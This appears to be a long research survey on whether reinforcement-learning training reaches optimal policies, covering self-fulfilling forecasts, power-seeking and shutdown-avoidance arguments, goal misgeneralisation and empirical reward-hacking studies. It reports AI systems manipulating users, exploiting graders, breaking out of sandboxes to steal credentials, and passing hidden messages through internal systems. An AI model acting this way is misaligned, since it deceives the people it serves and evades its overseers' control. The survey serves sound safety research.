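The best-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes a run so likely that its expected reward is 0.946, compared with 0.91 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. Starting from a forecast of 55%, supervised training leaves the public calm, while policy-gradient training leads to a probable bank run.

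In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues distinguished performatively stable forecasts, which are self-consistent like 10% and 90%, from the performatively optimal forecast, which scores best. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Perdomo's team proved that both repeated retraining on the latest outcomes and repeated gradient steps converge to stable points under suitable conditions. Stable and optimal forecasts rarely coincide. In 948 simulated problems with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced.

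The algorithm's name alone doesn't show whether training rewards a forecaster for influencing the events it predicts. Policy gradients give no credit for influence if the training questions are about events that happened before the forecaster answered. Supervised training can reward influence indirectly if engineers try many versions of the training procedure and keep the one whose forecasts score best after release. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) likewise notes that different training methods can lead to different causal diagrams, and so to different incentives.

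### When the world adapts to the policy

In the forecasting example, people react to each announcement. They can also react to the policy as a whole, as when drivers learn how autonomous cars behave and change their own driving. The policy gradient theorem assumes that rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so the standard gradient leaves out the effect of these slower reactions.

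Performative reinforcement learning studies such problems. Its usual method is to train a policy against the current environment, deploy it, let the environment change, and train again. This can converge to a stable policy, which is the best response to the environment it produces. But a different policy might produce an environment in which it earns more reward.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithm proved to reach the performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. It compares the total reward of slightly different policies, each in the environment that the policy itself produces, so its gradient estimate includes the environment's reaction. The proof uses a form of gradient domination. For any two policies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$,

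$$V(\pi_1)\le V(\pi_0)+\frac1D\max_{\pi}\big\langle\nabla V(\pi_0),\,\pi-\pi_0\big\rangle-\frac\mu2\|\pi_1-\pi_0\|^2,$$

where $V$ includes both the environment's reaction and an entropy bonus, and every policy must spend at least a share $D$ of its time in every state. If $\mu$ is not negative, every stationary point is optimal. The entropy bonus raises $\mu$ and the environment's sensitivity to the policy lowers it, so the guarantee requires the bonus to outweigh the policy's influence.

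This condition is demanding. For one state, three actions and almost no weight on future rewards, the theorem's formula requires an entropy coefficient of at least 6.9 times the rewards' sensitivity to the policy. With rewards like those of the three forecasts, a coefficient above about 0.032 would leave the best forecast with less than 90% of the probability. Meeting the formula's requirement while keeping the best forecast at 90% or more would take a sensitivity below about 0.005, which means that the policy could barely affect the rewards. The theorem proves that training can find and exploit this kind of influence, but only when the influence is weak. Ordinary training doesn't use the theorem's algorithm, so an analyst needs a separate reason to assume that it will reach the performative optimum.

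### The further premises

Even if training credits the forecaster with its influence on each event, four more things affect whether it learns to announce 2%.

1. **Parameter sharing.** Suppose the forecaster also answers questions it can't influence, about events that happen 90% of the time, and its parameters don't distinguish the two kinds of question. Announcing 2% instead of 90% gains 0.07 on the self-fulfilling questions but loses 0.77 on the others. It pays only if more than about 92% of the questions are self-fulfilling. A forecaster that can tell the questions apart faces no such trade-off, but shared features can still lead gradient ascent to the wrong action, as in the four small bandits.

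2. **Initial probability.** Suppose the forecaster nearly always announces 90% at first and announces 2% once in a million times. With softmax, exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the two announcements become equally likely only after about 18 million steps. If the 2% forecast starts at a probability of 1%, this takes about 1,900 steps. NPG with exact advantages needs only about 490 steps even from one in a million.

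3. **Number and size of steps.** A forecaster that learns from sampled announcements also needs small steps, or it may commit to 90% before it has tried 2% often enough. In the two-armed theorem, the largest safe step size is slightly below the reward gap, which is 0.07 here. At that step size, the 18 million steps become about 100 million.

4. **State coverage.** Training must include the situations in which influence is possible. People might start acting on the forecasts only after the forecaster has gained a large audience, which could take hundreds of good forecasts. A forecaster that never gets that far in training has no evidence that announcing 2% would pay. This is the difficulty of the 602-state chain.

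The argument must also use the full training objective, including any bonus or penalty. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 0.1, for example, the optimal forecaster announces 2% only 63% of the time.

### How close to optimal is close enough?

Most convergence theorems bound the shortfall in value, while incentive analysis predicts actions. In a bandit with a single best arm, a short calculation connects the two. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Every time the policy chooses another arm, it loses at least $\Delta$, so its shortfall $\varepsilon$ satisfies

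$$\varepsilon\ge\big(1-\pi(a^*)\big)\,\Delta,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi(a^*)\ge1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

For the forecaster, the gap is $0.9804-0.91=0.0704$. The shortfall must be no more than about 0.007 to guarantee that the forecaster announces 2% at least 90% of the time. A forecaster that always announces 90% never does what the analysis predicts, but it still earns 93% of the maximum reward, with a shortfall of 0.07.

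The bound is exact if the forecaster never announces 50%. A policy that announces 2% with probability 0.9 and 90% with probability 0.1 has a shortfall of 0.00704, so the shortfall alone cannot support a better guarantee.

In an MDP, the performance difference lemma gives a similar bound for each state that has a single best action:

$$\pi(a^*|s)\ge1-\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{d^\pi(s)\,\Delta(s)},$$

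where $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in the state and $\Delta(s)$ is the gap between the optimal $Q$-values of the two best actions. The bound is weak for rare states. If only one question in a thousand is self-fulfilling, the average shortfall over all questions must be below about 0.000007 to guarantee the same 90%.

This is a problem for safety arguments about rare opportunities, such as a chance to disable oversight. Because they are rare, they may have little effect on average training reward, so a system can be extremely close to optimal on average and still behave in almost any way when one arises. Large stakes partly make up for rarity, because a large gap has the same effect on the bound as frequent visits.

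### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Some incentive arguments go further and predict that the trained system will value reward itself, and would therefore seize control of whatever produces the reward, even if it had never done so in training. Turner (2022), who also led the work on power-seeking, rejects this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Policy-gradient training need not produce such a system, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that made the robot recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these updates,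 it has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

Turner also writes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little" to real systems. A table-based algorithm that tries every action in every state will eventually find any source of high reward. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so engineers would build one that explores less, and that robot might never try the reward button.

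The theory supports Turner on actions that training never samples, because a sampled policy gradient contains no direct evidence about their rewards. But it doesn't support such a sweeping dismissal for actions that training does sample. The three-forecast problem is a bandit, and if the forecaster tries all three announcements often enough, policy gradients can find the best one. The forecaster doesn't need to value reward or even represent it, because announcing 2% becomes more likely each time it earns more than the average.

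In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano argued that incomplete exploration could plausibly teach a system to value task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in training. If they didn't, he reasoned, a system that aimed at reward would score slightly higher, and gradient descent would favour it. Steve Byrnes replied that other influences, such as regularisation, could outweigh a slight difference in reward.

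If "complete the task" and "get the reward" are two policies that differ on 1% of training episodes, and the second earns 0.5 more on those episodes, their average rewards differ by 0.005. The bound on the best action's probability then guarantees that the second policy has 90% of the probability only if training comes within 0.0005 of optimal. If the two policies never differ in training, the gap is zero, and training can reach the optimum exactly without determining which one the system has learned. The system's behaviour in a new situation then depends on how the network generalises.

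Some critics questioned how general Turner's claim was. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does choose actions for the sake of reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner said the essay is about policy-gradient methods without such planning, including REINFORCE and PPO. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

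### Arguments that do not assume optimality

Several researchers have tried to rebuild the power-seeking argument on weaker premises. The simplest change is to assume nearly optimal policies instead of optimal ones, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends comparisons of power to this case. If every policy falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated power of each state changes only slightly, so a state with a large enough advantage in power keeps it. But the argument still requires training to get close to the optimum.

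If a system never discovers some actions in training, it may tend to do the opposite of what the argument predicts. Turner and colleagues describe a system that first goes left or right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two final states. On the right, it can reach any of three, but two of them each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. If the rewards of the five final states are independent random draws, the best one is on the right 60% of the time. A learner that never discovers the two rare actions chooses among only three final states, two of them on the left, so the best of these is on the left two-thirds of the time. Under the formal definition, an optimal system gains power by going right, but this learner can reach more final states by going left.

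Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaced optimality with retargetability. A training process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which outcome earns reward, changes which outcome the trained system brings about. Suppose a system could end up in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. For every reward function that leads it to shutdown, 99 reassigned versions lead it elsewhere. Counting reassignments therefore gives the same 1% for shutdown, without assuming that the system is optimal.

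For example, suppose training finds the highest-reward state 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the system in one of the 100 states at random. Averaged over reassignments, the system still ends in shutdown 1% of the time. If failed training instead always leaves it in shutdown, as might happen to a game character that dies unless it learns to play, the rate is about 41%. Poor training undermines the argument if the failures favour one outcome, but not necessarily otherwise. Exploration still matters, because engineers can't retarget training towards outcomes that the learner never finds.

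In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained system has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards, though not necessarily the one its designers intended. They consider a new situation in which the system can allow shutdown or avoid it. The training rewards do little to determine how the system values the outcomes available there, so many goals remain possible, and most of them favour staying on. Under simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that the system is likely to avoid shutdown.

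Much of Turner's criticism does not apply to this argument, since the learned goal might be to put away rubbish and not to obtain reward. But the argument assumes that training produces a system that has a goal and pursues it competently in new situations, which no theorem about policy gradients establishes. The arguments in both papers also require a reason to treat the possible rewards or goals as roughly equally likely. Designers choose rewards deliberately, and training may favour some goals over others, so counting the possibilities does not by itself give a probability.

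### Why a failure to converge does not make a system safe

Arguments about dangerous optimal policies can still apply to a trained system even if training can't be shown to reach the optimum. They would stop applying only if the dangerous behaviour appeared at the optimum and nowhere else. Policy gradients reinforce any action that does better than the policy's average, so the behaviour can emerge long before training reaches the best policy, or in a run that never does.

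Suppose the forecaster initially announces 50% about 95% of the time, 90% about 5% of the time, and 2% once in a thousand forecasts. The first update raises the logit of the 90% forecast about 34 times as much as that of the 2% forecast. With further training, the forecaster comes to announce 90% almost every time, and its average reward rises from 0.76 to about 0.91. It then improves little for a long time, because the 2% forecast has become too rare for updates to raise its probability quickly.

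Incentive analysis wrongly predicted that this forecaster would announce 2%. The forecaster still learned to exploit its influence, and the event is now much more likely than it was before training. If the event is a bank run, this outcome is worse than the optimum, since the optimal forecast would have reduced the chance of a run to 2%.

In the newspaper example, small steps from a forecast of 45% lead to a local optimum at 3%, which is too reassuring because the actual chance of a run is 8%. Small steps from 55% lead to a forecast that is too alarming. The two final forecasts are very different, but the influence term affects both, and neither is accurate.

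A safety argument would therefore have to show that harmful behaviour earns no more than average reward whenever training samples it, or that training never strengthens it through parameters it shares with other behaviour. Showing that training misses the global optimum would not be enough. The first condition holds for manipulation if a forecaster's score depends only on events that its announcements can't affect, because influencing events then earns it no reward, even if training stops far from the optimum.

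## Do trained systems behave like the optimal policies computed for them?

When a task is small enough, researchers can work out the reward-maximising behaviour in advance and compare it with what training produces. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two such tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In both, a learner can do better later by changing the situations it will face, which the designers don't want it to do.

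### Learners that can change their own future

In the reinforcement learning task, an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counted and the optimal policy was to defect. An agent failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

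Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, agents often learned to cooperate, although their own gradient updates still ignored future rewards. Cooperating raises an agent's reward at the next step, so agents that cooperate tend to score higher when the algorithm compares learners.

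To check this explanation, they replaced the population with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as incentive analysis predicts. Population-based training could produce cooperation even with one-step intervals, probably because agents that cooperated at one step also tended to have cooperated at the step before.

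Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. These runs started from a history chosen to favour cooperation, and without it the agent always learned to defect. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed almost equal. Whenever the agent switched to defecting, it earned 1/2 once and −1/2 after that, which pulled the estimate for defecting back down. These agents looked far-sighted because they had failed to find the optimal policy for their objective.

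The supervised task was to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent again did not produce this behavior, but population-based training often did.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the unwanted behaviour by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's choices benefited a different learner. But with ten learners rotated at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

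These tasks are so simple that limited network capacity can't explain the results. Plain REINFORCE reached the optimum of the objective used to compute its gradient. Population-based training added a second objective through selection, so an analyst who looked only at the gradient's objective would have mispredicted the resulting agents.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict users' clicks. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than with ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Rotating the learners did not reduce these changes. Nobody computed the optimal recommender, so the simulation shows only that selecting among learners increased the influence on users.

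### Training predictors to use their influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a predictor that forecasts the result of each action a user might take. The user picks an action based on the forecasts, and only the forecast for that action receives a score. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. With honest forecasts, the user picks the first, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the predictor instead forecasts 20% for the first action, the user picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

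Hudson trained small networks on a problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a gradient that included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. Forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but average accuracy over all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving at about the same time.

Scoring each predictor relative to a rival prevented this manipulation, because steering the user towards a predictable action helps both predictors equally and neither gains on the other. In networks that had already learned to manipulate, removing the influence term from the gradient also reduced the manipulation. Hudson did not compute the best achievable score, so the experiment shows the direction of training but not how close it came to the optimum.

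Two other experiments used simulated people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender learned to shift users' preferences. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. Near-optimality alone would not have guaranteed this result, because a policy can be close to optimal on average without exploiting such rare opportunities.

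Current forecasting systems often have no such influence during training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains its forecasting agents on questions that have already been resolved, with a reward based on the Brier score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes FutureWorld, which instead answers open questions and is rewarded after they resolve. This training could reward influence if people who can affect the events see the forecasts.

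### How often PPO finds a computed optimum

The broadest direct comparison comes from *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), which tabulated every state and transition in 155 common test environments and could therefore calculate an optimal policy for each. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155.

PPO's success depended strongly on whether always taking the action with the highest $Q$-value would be optimal, when the $Q$-values were computed for a policy that acts at random.

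| Is the best action under random play optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO missed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

The left-right system belongs in the second row. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the system acts at random after its first move, staying on the left is worth about 7.5 and crossing about 7.0, even though the optimal policy is to cross.

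A policy can miss the optimum and still lose little reward. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) lists returns for versions of these games with added randomness. In a short version of Alien, PPO scored 158.1, which matches the optimum after rounding. But in the longest listed version of Atlantis, it scored 6,051 out of a possible 7,933.

These experiments measure the distance to the optimum directly, but only for environments small enough to tabulate. They also can't show whether PPO would have succeeded with more steps.

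### Optimal in training, wrong afterwards

An agent can earn almost the maximum reward in training and still pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gives the standard example, an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which it has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the end.

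*CoinRun* (2023) later reproduced the result. An agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps still moved right, past the coin, on new levels. A second agent, which could also learn from the new levels but received no reward there, learned to go for the coin.

This is compatible with the convergence theorems. "Run to the end" and "get the coin" earn the same reward on every training level, so reaching the optimal value does not determine which one the agent learns. The coin is never elsewhere during training, so training can't correct the agent's behaviour on levels where it is.

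More varied training gives the two policies different rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then found coins placed anywhere in the level.

Missing misplaced coins during training may reduce an agent's average reward only slightly. If 2% of training levels had a misplaced coin and an agent missed all of those coins but no others, it would still average 9.8 out of 10. Only training that came within 0.2 of the optimal average reward would rule out that policy. The CoinRun experiments therefore provide no evidence that training fails to reach an optimum, but they show that optimality in training isn't enough to predict behaviour elsewhere.

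### Which loophole does training find?

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It shows that training can find high-reward behaviour that nobody wanted, but the exploit it finds isn't always the one that earns the most reward.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with the only reward coming from another language model that judged the answers. Some judges accept meaningless responses as correct, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". But the starting model almost never wrote such responses. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 types of exploit studied. Three control runs, with no exploits added, showed no reward hacking in 300 steps.

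Lyu and colleagues then added the exploits at different rates to a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning. For each exploit, they calculated its "exposure", the expected number of rewarded examples per training step. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the model writes in 2% of responses and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of $256\times0.02\times0.6\approx3.1$. An exploit that the model writes in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2.

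Reward hacking took hold in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest exposure, and in 6 of them it was also the one the judge accepted most often. An analyst who predicted that the highest-reward exploit would spread first would therefore have been wrong in the other 6.

This agrees with the softmax theory, in which an action's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Lyu and colleagues tested a score of this form with GRPO's scaling. It also identified the first exploit in all 12 runs, and was slightly better than exposure at separating exploits that spread from those that did not.

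Reward hacking became established only on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. When most responses in a group fail, GRPO gives a rare accepted exploit a large advantage.

Six further runs each started with two exploits, and in every run the judge accepted the initially rarer one more often. The exploit with the higher exposure always spread first. In two runs this was the rarer exploit, because the judge accepted it three times as often as the other. In the remaining four it was the more common exploit. The rarer exploit overtook it in three of those four, after 10, 20 and 130 steps. In the fourth, the judge accepted the more common exploit 61% of the time and the rarer one 90%, but the model stopped producing the rarer one before it could take over. The run ended with the worse exploit, much as softmax training can get stuck on a good but suboptimal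 action.

That run had clearly not reached the optimum, since always using the other exploit would have earned more, but 300 steps are too few to show whether it would have stayed stuck. Lyu and colleagues also added the exploits deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

How soon reward hacking becomes common during training depends on more than how often the model hacks at the start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and measures when at least half the responses first contained a hack. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach this point, and the time also varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

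Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict the median time until reward hacking in a larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. They also used it to reorder the training problems, and the model then trained 96.6% longer before reward hacking became common. Reordering the problems doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, so we can't predict when a model will start to hack from the optimal policy alone.

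### Reward hacking in production-style training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's production programming environments also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests. The researchers had described the hacks in prompts or in synthetic training documents, so the models did not have to invent them.

Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The environment had three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. When the prompt described the loopholes but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to exploit them under most settings.

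In another version, the prompts gave no hints, and the models learned about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get even this result, partly by sampling more responses to each problem.

Reward depended only on passing the tests and using the right format, so a correctly formatted hack that worked on every problem would be optimal. The GPT-OSS models did not find this optimum, even though it was simple and the documents had described it. The Olmo models moved towards it. In one run with hints, an Olmo model learned to hack and later stopped, which shows that a model can lose a high-reward behaviour during training.

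Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments known to be hackable. The model learned to reward hack, and in simulated tests it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It had made no such attacks before this training. Its written reasoning gave high priority to satisfying the grader. This is evidence that policy-gradient training can produce the reward-seeking that Turner had initially considered unlikely.

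But when a test had no clear grader, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current episode. This finding fits the results of Krueger and colleagues, whose REINFORCE agents ignored rewards excluded from their updates. The finding does not support the broader prediction that a system trained on reward will try to secure future reward. Selection among many training runs could still add a longer-term incentive, as population-based training did.

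*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned hacks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned.

### What hacking rates reveal about optimality

The optimal policy can't be computed for most deployed systems, so the evidence is indirect. One approach is to compare related models before and after reinforcement learning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found an exploit rate of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had received more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that these rates depend on the tasks and that the comparison covers only one family of models.

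In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on a programming test outside the training environment was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning. In training, the model could override the program that checked its answers, while on the new test it wrote code tailored to the visible test cases. These results suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency to exploit scoring flaws, but they don't show how close the models were to the maximum reward.

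*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects reward-hacking rates for more recent models. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a programming benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions had copied a known answer.

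A high rate of attempted hacking doesn't mean the behaviour is optimal. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 on a web research test, it found 18 attempts to recover the answer key, and only two succeeded. These rates also come from evaluations, so they partly reflect how the model generalised from training.

Evidence from training suggests gradual improvement. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first using it to pass messages to one another and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI revoked that access and continued training, and within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that when o3's instructions conflicted with what it believed the grader wanted, it increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

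If training brought more capable models closer to a hacking optimum, hacking should become more common as capability increases. Rogero finds mixed evidence for this. Cursor's report and the ImpossibleBench benchmark generally found more hacking in more capable models, each with an exception for one company's models, while SpecBench found less. Capability could affect the rate in both directions, because a more capable model can find more exploits but can also solve more tasks honestly, and an honest solution that passes every test gets the same reward as a hack.
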